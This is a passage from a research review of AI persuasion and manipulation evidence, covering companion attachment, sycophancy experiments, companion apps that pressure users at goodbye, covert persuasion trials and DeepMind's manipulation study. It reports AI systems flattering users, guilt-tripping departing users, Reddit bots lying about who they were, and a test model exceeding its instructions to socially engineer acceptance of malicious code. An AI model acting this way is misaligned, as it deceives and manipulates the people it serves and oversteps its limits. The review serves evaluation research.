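The month with a warm model also had no measurable effect on participants' emotional health (0.00 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval -0.05 to 0.05), so any average effect is likely to be very small. People who discussed personal matters had very slightly worse emotional health afterward than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 standard deviations. But an average can't rule out serious harm to a few people, and even 10 minutes a day is far less than some people spend with an AI companion.

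People became most attached to moderately warm models, because the warmest version put them off. On Kirk and colleagues' scale, attachment peaked at 0.5, and the typical model released in 2025 scored 0.28. Models had become warmer each year since 2023, so current ones may be closer to the peak.

Some users outside the laboratory seem to form stronger attachments. When the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, users reported reactions resembling grief, as De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp note in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). Nobody knows how many users reacted that way.

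The British trial didn't directly test whether attachment makes people easier to persuade, which is what evaluators most need to know. The nearest evidence is the simulated romance scam by Gressel and colleagues, but its participants thought their friend was human. People who know their companion is software may enjoy its company and still ignore its investment advice.

### Agreement and praise

Flattery between people is less powerful than its reputation suggests. Gordon's 1996 meta-analysis of 69 studies found that flattery and similar tactics make people like the flatterer, but this liking doesn't reliably lead to rewards for the flatterer. Obvious flattery also tends to backfire.

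People may find flattery harder to spot when it comes from a machine. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Participants saw agreeable chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Brief chats with an agreeable chatbot made participants' views more extreme and more certain. The chats also made participants more likely to rate themselves above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

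The best-known experiments concern personal quarrels. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time. The researchers then asked 800 Americans to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a model that either endorsed or criticised what they had done.

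People who talked to the agreeing model were more convinced that they were right (by 1.04 points on a seven-point scale) and less willing to repair the relationship (by 0.49 points). They also trusted the model more, rating its competence and integrity 6% to 9% higher, and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. In two other experiments, where people imagined being in someone else's quarrel, the effect on willingness to repair the relationship was two to three times as large. The live conversations are a better guide because people know more about their own quarrels and care more about them.

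An exploratory analysis covered the messages participants wrote to the other person in the conflict. After a critical reply from the AI, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after an agreeing one. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, although nobody sent the messages.

The main weakness of these experiments is that they compare an agreeing model with a critical one, so part of the gap may come from the critical model talking people into apologising rather than the agreeing model talking them out of it. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared an agreeing model with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people. A single conversation with the agreeing model did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. However,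 Cheng and colleagues found that people often take neutral replies as agreement, so this comparison may understate the effect.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested how chatting with an AI affects people's decisions, compared with not chatting at all. They gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either chatted with an AI or didn't. The AI offered 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it moved people away from their leanings, and those who started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without a chat. A more sycophantic version weakened this effect but still didn't make people more extreme than those who had no chat. Most of the 249 researchers they surveyed had expected the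 ordinary AI to push people further apart.

These results probably differ because the decisions were different. Someone choosing investments can learn something useful even from a model that flatters them, and has little pride at stake. Someone asking about a quarrel can learn less, because the model has only their account of it, and they want to be in the right. Sycophancy therefore seems most dangerous when the user is the model's only source of information.

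The experiments also had conflicting results about what users want. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging model, and 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeing one. Conlon and Schwardmann found that users found the extra-sycophantic version less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. The ordinary one was already quite sycophantic, so people may like agreement only up to a point. If so, competition for users would keep models sycophantic without making them steadily more so.

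Flattery may matter more when repeated than in any single conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a trial in which 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with an assigned AI every other day for three weeks or had no AI. People given the agreeing model became more inclined than those given the neutral one to ask the AI for advice relative to friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also less satisfied with their real-life social contact, at 5.51 points against 5.70. But they spent no less time with other people, felt no less understood by them and showed no loss of intellectual humility. The changes were small, but three weeks is short compared with how long people keep using an assistant.

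### Unpredictable rewards

Psychologists have known since the 1950s that animals are slowest to give up on a lever when it rewards them after an unpredictable number of presses. Slot machines work the same way, and critics say social media feeds do too, since most posts are dull and a few are delightful. A chatbot could have a similar effect because its replies differ each time, and a companion app may suddenly offer to show the user a selfie.

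This analogy isn't evidence about AI. Kirk and colleagues varied a model's warmth and memory, not how predictable its best replies were, so even a clear rise in wanting can't show that unpredictability caused it. The analogy is also imperfect. A chatbot gives a decent answer nearly every time, so its rewards are more predictable than a slot machine's. A larger dose of an addictive drug usually deepens dependence, whereas the warmest model put people off.

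One result from real users does suggest a habit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed users of Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters, and contacted them again about a year later. People for whom the app had been a bigger part of daily life at the start had nearly double the odds of still using it. Those who had used it mainly for companionship were no more likely than others to have stayed. However, the more intense users may simply have enjoyed the app more, which wouldn't make their continued use an addiction.

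### Apps that resist a goodbye

Some companion apps put pressure on users at the moment they try to leave. De Freitas and colleagues tested six popular ones by having GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations with each. After four exchanges the simulated user said goodbye, and two people judged whether the app's reply was manipulative:

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
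| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average for the first five apps, which excludes Flourish, is 37.4%. Flourish is a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, and its clean record suggests that developers can avoid the problem. The test can't show whether the other companies intended these replies, because a model that plays a clingy character may have learned the lines from fiction.

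Real users meet this pressure in fewer than 37.4% of conversations, because many leave without saying goodbye. De Freitas and colleagues found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three other sets of chats. At those rates, an average app would pressure departing users in about 4% to 9% of conversations. The figure would be higher for the most engaged users, since more than half of long conversations included a farewell.

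To find out whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion replied either with an ordinary farewell or with one of five tactics, and people could leave whenever they liked:

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time before leaving | Further messages |
|---|---|---|---|
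| Ordinary farewell | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Claims that leaving will hurt it | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Demands an answer | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| Acts out holding the user back | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.6 |

All five tactics kept people chatting longer, but enjoyment did not explain why. Curiosity explained much of the effect when the chatbot hinted that it had more to say, and anger explained some of the extra messages after every tactic. Guilt explained none of the effect, perhaps because 15 minutes is too short to feel responsible for a chatbot. Many people stayed to be polite. In a sample of those who sent another message, 75% repeated that they were leaving.

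The five tactics take up little of a user's time, adding 44 seconds on average. Someone who says goodbye once a day and meets a tactic 37.4% of the time would lose less than two hours a year. Months of attachment could make the tactics more powerful, or users could learn to ignore them. The tactics also hurt the company, since people who saw them were more inclined to give up the app. The result is more useful as a measure of how readily a system manipulates people than of how much time they lose. A system that often claims to suffer when its user leaves may also use guilt to get something more valuable than a longer conversation.

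### Heavy use and loneliness

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran one of the largest trials of ordinary chatbot use, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their own choice.

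These randomised comparisons produced somewhat surprising differences, none much more than a tenth of a point on scales of four or five points. People who used either voice ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than people who typed. Those assigned personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than those with a free choice, but less dependent. The researchers also adjusted these results for how long people chatted. This can distort them, because the type of chatbot affected chat time too. People spent about 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice.

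The press has paid more attention to the finding that people who chatted longer each day ended up lonelier, socialised less, and showed more dependence and problematic use. But participants chose how long to chat, so this is only a correlation. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might have become lonelier and therefore chatted more. The researchers adjusted for loneliness at the start of the trial, but that can't correct for something that happened later. The same problem affects their finding that the advantages of voice disappeared among heavy users.

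The trial also can't show whether using ChatGPT was better or worse for people than not using it, because every participant used it. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks, but the researchers note that holidays or the season could explain this. Participants used ChatGPT for only 5.3 minutes a day on average, and the heaviest user averaged 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who talk to a companion for hours.

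Only an experiment that changes how much people use AI can settle the question of cause. Zhao and colleagues ran one with 625 active ChatGPT users, who had to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. The longer break reduced loneliness a little (p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after people went back to AI (p = 0.02). Those who took the longer break also met more people face to face and spent more time socialising.

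Attachment probably wasn't the reason, because 84% of the participants used AI mostly for productivity. They described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to ChatGPT. So an assistant may make its users a little lonelier just because they ask colleagues for help less often. The evidence is modest because participants knew which group they were in, and people willing to give up AI for two weeks may be unusual.

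Zhang and colleagues found that Character.AI users who were still deeply involved with the app after a year reported lower well-being, and that less time with other people accounted for much of the link. But they measured well-being, app use and social contact at the same time, so the unhappiness could have come first. Involvement at the start of the year did not directly predict well-being at the end, and nearly two-thirds of the original 1,182 users did not answer the second survey.

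### Delusions and self-harm

News reports and lawsuits describe people who became delusional or killed themselves after long conversations with chatbots. The best estimates of how common such danger is among chatbot users still come from OpenAI, which reported that 0.07% of its weekly users show signs of possible psychosis or mania and 0.15% show signs of suicidal planning or intent. These figures don't establish whether chatbots caused the danger.

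Many tragedies would follow heavy chatbot use even if chatbots were harmless. Epidemiologists report that roughly 25 of every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, 800 million ChatGPT users would include 200,000 new cases a year, and some of those people will have talked to it at length as they became ill. Delusions have also long drawn on the technology of the day, including radio and television.

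But a real effect could easily go unnoticed. If chatbots raised the rate from 25 to 30 in 100,000, they would cause 40,000 extra cases a year among those users. A randomised trial would need about 1.7 million people in each group, followed for a year, to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. No trial of that size is likely, so the lack of experimental proof is weak evidence of safety.

Agreement makes healthy people more certain, so people who blame chatbots plausibly argue that a model that agrees with a paranoid idea for weeks could do the same to someone who is losing touch with reality. *Situating Vulnerability* argues that many small affirmations can make a delusion more coherent. Sceptics reply that most of the people in these cases were probably already ill or in crisis, and that people in crisis turn to whatever is available. Feeling a bit more certain about a quarrel is also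 very different from believing that one is being followed.

Both sides can be right about the same person, because illness may lead someone to a chatbot, which may then make the illness worse or keep them from seeing a doctor. Earlier illness weakens the claim that the chatbot started the problem, but it doesn't reduce the resulting harm or excuse the developer, who knows that some users are ill.

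Chatbots may also prevent some deaths. *Situating Vulnerability* cites research in which companion apps eased suicidal thoughts among students who had nobody else to talk to. Like the reports of harm, that research can't show what would have happened without the app. The evidence doesn't establish whether chatbots increase or reduce suicide overall.

Developers could narrow the uncertainty with data they already have. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic, then withdrew it within days. Comparing signs of mania or suicidal intent in the same users before, during and after the update would help separate the model's effect from illness they already had. The update may have been too brief to give a clear answer, but companies change their models often, and they could release the next change to a random half of users first.

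### The argument over priority

The case for testing dependence first is that AI companions can keep renewing their influence for months and already reach many young people. The worst outcomes are also irreversible, and the people most at risk are the least likely to volunteer for an experiment.

The case against is that month-long trials have found almost no average harm, and that AI companionship has benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or journaling, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer worked better than texting with an AI, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person. Discouraging people from using AI companions could therefore leave some of them lonelier,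 particularly those with nobody to text.

On present evidence, the effect of AI companions could be anywhere from slightly helpful to catastrophic for a small group. The harm from dependence is less certain than the harm from fraud, where victims' losses are already well documented, so dependence is one of the areas where good research is most likely to change someone's mind. It also takes the longest to study, which gives evaluators a reason to start early even if they suspect that other weaknesses do more damage.

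### Separating attachment, agreement and habit

One trial could test all three mechanisms. Researchers would randomly assign people a companion that is warm or neutral, that agrees readily or gives a balanced view, and that sends occasional surprises at fixed or unpredictable times. With 100 people in each of the eight combinations, every comparison would be between two groups of 400, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2. If 11% dropped out, as in Kirk and colleagues' study, the researchers would need to recruit about 900 people. They should also add a group with no chatbot and run the trial for at least three months.

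The trial should also measure dependence directly. After three months, researchers could ask everyone to stop using the app for a week, pay them the same whether or not they manage it, and use the app's records to count how many return early. They could compare people who had said they wanted to cut down with those who hadn't. Before the break, the companion could ask people to do something harmless but inconvenient, such as switch to a slightly worse phone plan in a simulated shop. If people with a warm companion agree more often than people with a neutral one, attachment makes them easier to persuade.

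Tests of sycophancy should include questions that have a right answer, so that evaluators can tell whether a person's confidence is justified. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) used such a task, in which 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule while a chatbot's feedback either confirmed or challenged their guesses. Personal conflicts rarely have a right answer, but evaluators could recruit both people involved and, a week later, ask the one who didn't use the chatbot whether the other had apologized.

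Checking how a model responds to a goodbye is much cheaper, and evaluators can repeat it for every new model. With 200 simulated farewells, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points either way when the true rate is near 37%, which is enough to tell Talkie from Chai. Evaluators should include simulated users who have talked to the companion for weeks, since four exchanges may not bring out its clingiest replies. Trials shouldn't deliberately expose people with a history of psychosis or suicidal thoughts to a sycophantic companion. To study the effects on these people, researchers will have to rely on staged releases of safer versions and on records of real use, with the users' consent.

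## How long influence lasts and how much survives outside experiments

Unlike a companion chatbot, a campaign chatbot may get only one conversation with each person, so it matters how much of the effect remains weeks later. After a month, people typically keep a third to two-fifths of the change an AI conversation made to their political opinions. It is less clear how often people would have such conversations if researchers weren't paying them.

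### Measuring what remains

Researchers usually run the follow-up survey about a month later. Retention is the difference between the treatment and control groups at that point, divided by the immediate difference. If a chatbot initially raised support by 10 points and the groups still differ by 4 points a month later, retention is 40%. If the 4-point difference has a margin of error of 2 points, the true retention could be from 20% to 60%.

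Dropout can also distort estimates of how much of the effect lasts. Suppose participants moved 10 points on average on the day, but those who answer the follow-up survey had moved 12 and now differ from the control group by 4.8. They have kept 40% of the effect, but dividing 4.8 by everyone's 10 points gives 48%. Researchers can avoid this error by using the same people for both figures. It is harder to correct for people leaving the two groups for different reasons. If the chatbot annoyed some participants into quitting, those who stay will look more persuaded than the full group was.

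Most calculations assume a constant half-life:

effect after time t = immediate effect × 2^(−t / half-life)

With 40% left after one month, this formula gives 16% after two months and less than 1% after six. But the opinion change might also drop quickly and then settle at 40%. Over a year, the steady decline is equivalent to about 1.1 months at full strength and the plateau to at least 4.8, which would more than quadruple the harm under the working rule. Another survey at three months would largely distinguish these patterns, since 6% of the change would remain under the steady decline and 40% under the plateau.

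Influence doesn't need to last once it has led someone to do something they can't undo, such as the Arup transfers. To change a vote, it only has to last until election day. If a chatbot's effect on opinion has a half-life of three weeks, about a tenth of the effect remains on election day when the chatbot persuades a voter ten weeks earlier, and nearly all of it remains when the chatbot persuades her the night before.

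### What people keep after talking to an AI

Four sets of experiments give retention figures:

| Study | Subject | Follow-up | Effect remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | British political issues | One month | 36% to 42% |
| Chen and colleagues | College fees for undocumented immigrants | Five weeks | About 38% |
| Lin and colleagues | Election candidates | One month | About a third |
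| Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) | Arguments against conspiracy theories | Two months | Nearly all |

The three political results have similar half-lives, roughly 19 to 25 days. The range for Hackenburg and colleagues comes from two sets of conversations with GPT-4o. Vargiu and Nai report the figure for Lin and colleagues.

The conspiracy experiment is the exception, because conversations with GPT-4 cut belief by 20% and the reduction was still there two months later (Linch 2026, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought). One possible reason is that people keep hearing arguments about immigration or candidates from the news and friends, which pull their opinions back to where they were, while few people regularly hear new arguments for a conspiracy theory such as a faked moon landing. A specific rebuttal may also be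 easier to remember than a general argument for a policy.

There is almost no evidence on whether false beliefs, the ones that worry evaluators most, last as long. Researchers who mislead participants normally have to correct them before they leave, as Costello and colleagues did in their later experiments, so they can't measure how much of the false belief would have remained two months later.

### Campaigns, doorsteps and the sleeper effect

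Field experiments on human persuaders suggest that we should expect smaller effects. In 2018 Kalla and Broockman combined 49 of them and estimated that campaign contact has an average effect of zero on whom Americans vote for in general elections. Contact months before an election did sometimes persuade people when researchers measured the effect immediately, but that effect had disappeared by election day. Closer to the election, contact had little effect even at first, probably because most voters had already picked a side.

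The effects of deep canvassing can last for months. In a 2016 experiment in Miami, Broockman and Kalla found that doorstep conversations of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. Three later experiments with 6,869 voters found small effects (d = 0.08) that lasted at least four months. AI models were less persuasive with deep canvassing when the effect was measured the same day, but ranking strategies by immediate effect could miss the ones that last, so the choice between strategies should wait for a follow-up.

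A message's effect can also grow with time. In the sleeper effect, people discount a message because they distrust its source, then forget the source but remember the argument. In a 2004 meta-analysis, Kumkale and Albarracín found that this happens mainly when the arguments are convincing and people learn the reason for distrust after the message. A chatbot that argues well and turns out later to work for a lobby group would meet both conditions. So when a warning seems to have worked, researchers should test people again a month later.

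### Eight weeks of covert argument

The trials of AI persuasion described so far mostly chose the subject and made sure that people discussed it. A field experiment published in November 2026 waited for the subject to come up. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks and randomly assigned them to three groups:

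| Group | Chatbot | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift on a yes-or-no policy question (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert | Argued against the user's earlier view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally | 0.034 | 1 |
| Overt | Ordinary chatbot, then one openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 |
| Comparison | Ordinary chatbot only | – | – |

The overt group makes the covert result much more informative. One conversation moved people in that group by 0.36 standard deviations, so similar participants could be persuaded about this policy. Without that comparison, stubborn participants or fixed views on the policy could explain the covert result.

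The covert effect may be zero. If the groups were equal in size, its rough 95% interval is -0.05 to 0.12, though adjusting for people's starting views would narrow it. The top of that range is only a third of the overt effect. On the yes-or-no question, the same rough calculation gives a margin of about 4 points either way. The experiment therefore shows convincingly that covert argument did far less than an overt conversation, but it can't rule out a shift of a point or two, enough to decide a close election. Reliably detecting a one-point shift would take about 39,000 people per group.

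How to read the result depends on exposure, meaning how often users raised the policy at all:

average effect = share of users who raised the topic × effect on those users

If one user in ten raised the policy and the chatbot moved them as much as an overt conversation would, the average shift would be 0.036, almost exactly what Kalla found. In that case covert argument works well, and people are safe only because they seldom ask a chatbot about that policy. If every user raised it, each moved about a tenth as far as in an overt conversation, which would mean that a remark made during another task persuades hardly anyone.

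The averages fit both accounts equally well. To tell which is right, researchers would compare users of the covert chatbot who raised economic policy with users of the ordinary chatbot who did. Comparing users of the covert chatbot who raised it with those who didn't would be misleading, because the two groups probably differ in other ways.

Fading explains at most part of the gap between the covert and overt effects. The overt conversation came at the end, so its effect had probably faded little, while some covert arguments were nearly eight weeks old. If the covert effects had the half-life found in the study of college fees, arguments spread evenly over eight weeks would keep about half their effect on average. Correcting for this would double the covert effect of 0.034, but it would still be less than a fifth of the overt effect.

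Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. That seems right for political opinions, at least while assistants wait for users to choose the subject. The argument would be less convincing if an assistant raised politics unprompted or slanted its answers on every issue at once.

We can infer little from this result about most other weaknesses, because getting people exposed to the persuasion is rarely a problem there. The 50 analysts in Anthropic's trial asked the agent for help with the decisions it was trying to steer. A scammer chooses the subject, and a companion's users come back for the relationship. People also ask chatbots about their symptoms and savings without being encouraged to. A covert trial on one of those subjects might find a much larger effect, and Kalla's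 three-group design would suit it if the hidden advice were harmless.

### Politics by telephone

A telephone call is closer to how campaigns reach voters. *Researchers used AI phone calls* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment, published in PNAS, in which Ethan Busby and colleagues had AI callers talk to about 4,300 American adults about government spending. Participants first answered three questions about spending on national defence and three about spending on aid to the poor. Half of them then discussed defence and half discussed aid, with a caller that sounded like a man or a woman.

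Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian news report, describes an experiment in which an AI caller running on GPT-4o argued against each participant's position for two or three minutes. On average, participants moved towards the caller's side, and they moved further on defence than on aid to the poor. Women tended to move further than men, although the researchers could not randomise gender. Whether the caller's voice was male or female made no meaningful difference, so evaluators have little reason to pay to test it.

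The calls show that even very short spoken persuasion works. But the participants had signed up through a survey company and knew they would be talking to an AI, so we can't conclude that it would also work on people who are called unexpectedly and can hang up.

### The missing effects

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI persuasion has had no visible effect on elections so far, which would be surprising if AI models persuade better than elite debaters. American campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the 2026 midterms. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending, yet polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One campaign used a chatbot to text voters. Only 1.7% of them replied, and only 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed in touch with it for an hour or more.

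Foreign influence operations also seem to have had little success. OpenAI's first report on operations that used its models covered five, and none scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. Tadepalli argues that persuasion works better in experiments because they test "easy-mode persuasion", in which people have volunteered their attention and trust the source by default.

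Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, also argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) point out in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* that most experiments also don't measure whether people see AI campaigning as legitimate.

The argument about attention is strong, but the election results add little to it. Suppose the text-message chatbot moved everyone who replied by 10 points. With a reply rate of 1.7%, the average voter on the list would move by 0.17 points, too little to detect in an election where the polls were off by four points. The low reply rate is good evidence that the effect was small, whatever the election result. Many campaigns also used AI texting mainly to hear from voters and only sometimes to persuade them, according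 to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*.

The advertising figures are even weaker evidence. The advertisements were videos made with AI, so their failure doesn't show how well AI persuades people in conversation. Nobody knows how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements either, and a party that is losing may well spend more on them.

OpenAI's reports may miss successful operations, because the company can report only on accounts it has found, and accounts with clumsy posts and no followers may be the easiest to find. But any absence of evidence could be explained away like this, so the possibility shouldn't count for much unless someone finds a hidden operation that worked.

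The best candidate for evidence of AI persuasion in a real setting is an experiment that University of Zurich researchers ran on Reddit without telling its users. Their AI accounts joined r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. Linch reports that the accounts changed minds at a rate that put them in the 98th percentile of the forum's users. In OpenAI's own test, paid raters had placed similar arguments by GPT-4o at about the 78th. The Reddit accounts also lied about who they were. One posed as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) studied the tactics these accounts used before the experiment was stopped.

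The Reddit experiment and Kalla's seem to conflict. Both used AI covertly on people going about their normal business, but it persuaded people on Reddit and did very little in Kalla's experiment. The most likely explanation is that the Reddit users had come to have their views challenged, while the people in Kalla's experiment had come for help with something else. This fits Simon's point about attention.

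Some effects are also missing outside experiments because few AI systems attempt political persuasion. Before the midterms, judges read 576 of ChatGPT's answers to questions about how to vote and found only two outright endorsements (Tameez, 2026, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*). That could change if a developer or a government wanted a model to persuade voters.

Linch guesses that current AI is more persuasive than an ordinary person but less so than a typical professional, giving the lack of visible effects more weight than the experiments. That seems about right for mass opinion, but it would be wrong to extend it to fraud or to influence over a few important people, which Tadepalli's essay doesn't cover and opinion polls could never reveal. Such attempts may need to persuade only one person. AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) describes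 a test in which a model, trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge, went beyond its instructions and used social engineering to get the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code.

### Undoing the influence

The most effective remedy on record is a point-by-point rebuttal, which more than reversed GPT-4o's effect on belief in conspiracy theories, but a rebuttal can't recover money someone has already sent. When an action is irreversible, protection has to come before it, for example through a delay on large payments.

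AI labels do much less, because knowing that a machine wrote an argument gives people no reason to think it is wrong. *Slapping an "AI-generated" label on political messages doesn't stop people from believing* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read messages about public policies. The messages moved opinion by almost 10 points and were just as persuasive with an AI label as with one naming a human expert, although most people believed the labels.

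Warning people about possible bias in AI models can make the models less persuasive, but most of the effect remained in a survey experiment with 2,144 Americans. The strongest of several warnings, shown just before a conversation with ChatGPT, reduced its persuasive effect by 28% (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%).

Inoculation tries to prepare people earlier by showing them a weak example of a misleading technique, such as a fake expert, and explaining the trick so that they recognise it later. The effect fades, and it fades faster when nothing refreshes people's memory. Maertens and colleagues (2021) tested a game in which players learn the tricks by posing as producers of fake news. Protection lasted at least three months when researchers kept testing the players, but faded considerably within two months when they didn't, so the tests seem to have worked as reminders.

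In five further experiments with 11,759 people, published in 2025, Maertens and colleagues found that the effect of inoculation by text or video could last a month, while the game's effect tended to wear off sooner. The effects faded mainly because people forgot, and a short reminder helped restore the protection. These experiments measured how well people judged misleading posts and headlines. A chatbot that answers objections is harder to resist, so its users might need reminders more often than once a month.

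## What current evaluations measure

An eight-week field experiment like Kalla's is hard to complete before a model is released, so evaluators mostly use quicker tests. Gausen lists five kinds, roughly from cheapest to most expensive: checking whether a model refuses harmful requests, having it talk to a simulated user, asking experts to provoke bad behaviour, analysing records of real use, and running randomised trials with people. The first two, which need no human participants, are the most common.

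### Google DeepMind's nine studies

In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the most varied trial of AI manipulation with human participants. They ran nine studies, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (Britain, the United States and India). They recruited 10,101 participants from crowd-work websites and tested Gemini 3 Pro.

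Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies they rated a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the finance studies they divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In the health studies they chose between two invented supplements, one stronger and the other with fewer side effects. About a third then read six cards that favoured one side. The rest exchanged at least five rounds of messages with Gemini, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. Under "explicit steering", Gemini also had instructions to use manipulative tactics. Under "non-explicit steering", it had no instructions about tactics and was told not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

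The researchers counted two changes of belief. People who started on the opposite side had changed sides if they crossed the midpoint of the scale. People who started neutral or already on the favoured side had strengthened their view if they moved at least halfway to the end, for example from 60 to 80. Participants could then take two actions, one free and one that put part of their bonus pay at stake. The paper reports odds ratios, but its counts of participants give percentages, which are easier to read:

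| Outcome | Cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: signed a petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
| Policy: donated to a campaign group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened view | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
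| Finance: staked a bonus on their strategy | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened view | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: paid for a trial of the supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The model had its largest effects on beliefs about finance. Its effects on behaviour were much smaller. Compared with the cards, it significantly increased petition signing and bonus staking, but not donations, requests for advice or supplement purchases.

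Even the increase in staking is hard to interpret. The measure counts people who put the bonus into the strategy they had chosen, even if that strategy did not favour the fund the model promoted. Some may have staked the money because talking about investments made them more confident, whichever fund they preferred.

In health, the model did no better on most measures than the cards the control group read. Under non-explicit steering, it strengthened fewer people's views than the cards did, and participants rated it much less helpful in health (2.71 out of 5) than in finance (3.90) or policy (4.25). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on medical topics made it follow its script closely. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like customer reviews. Under explicit steering, a larger share of people changed sides in health (55%) than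 in policy (49%). Health therefore looks safest only when the model is compared with the cards, so a ranking of subjects by risk depends partly on what the control group reads.

The results also varied by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, for instance, they were more willing to commit themselves and to pay, although fewer of them strengthened their views. These comparisons combine the people who talked to the model with those who read the cards, so they don't show that the AI itself had more influence in one country than in another. But the different responses to the exercise as a whole are a good reason to test in more than one country.

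### Why more tactics did not mean more success

Akbulut and colleagues also used an AI judge to look for eight manipulative tactics in the model's replies:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- false promises
- false urgency or scarcity
- pressure to conform
- maligning an out-group
- making people doubt their surroundings, such as the news or the people they know
- making people doubt their own perception

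They counted these tactics only in the policy conversations. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Fear, maligning and guilt were the most common.

Tactics were more than three times as frequent under explicit steering, but the share of people who changed sides on policy was only about 4 percentage points higher. That difference could be due to chance, though the true difference could be as large as 10 points. People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them when the model maligned a group or cast doubt on their surroundings.

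Appeals to guilt and fear may put people off, but the model may also have turned to them because people were already resisting. The model could use ordinary arguments under both kinds of steering, and these probably accounted for most of the persuasion, as facts did in the political trials. The list of tactics also omits flattery, false friendship and the selective use of true facts.

The count is unreliable in difficult cases. The AI judge was right about 95% of clear examples but agreed with human labels on only 57% of a harder set. Experts and laypeople also disagreed with each other about the harder cases, so a better judge wouldn't fully solve the problem.

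Elsewhere, explicit steering did raise the share of people who changed sides in health, from 41% to 55%, and the share who strengthened their view in finance, from 42% to 49%. Nobody counted tactics in those conversations, so it isn't clear whether tactics caused the increases. Evaluators should count them there before concluding that they don't matter.

### The UK institute's trials

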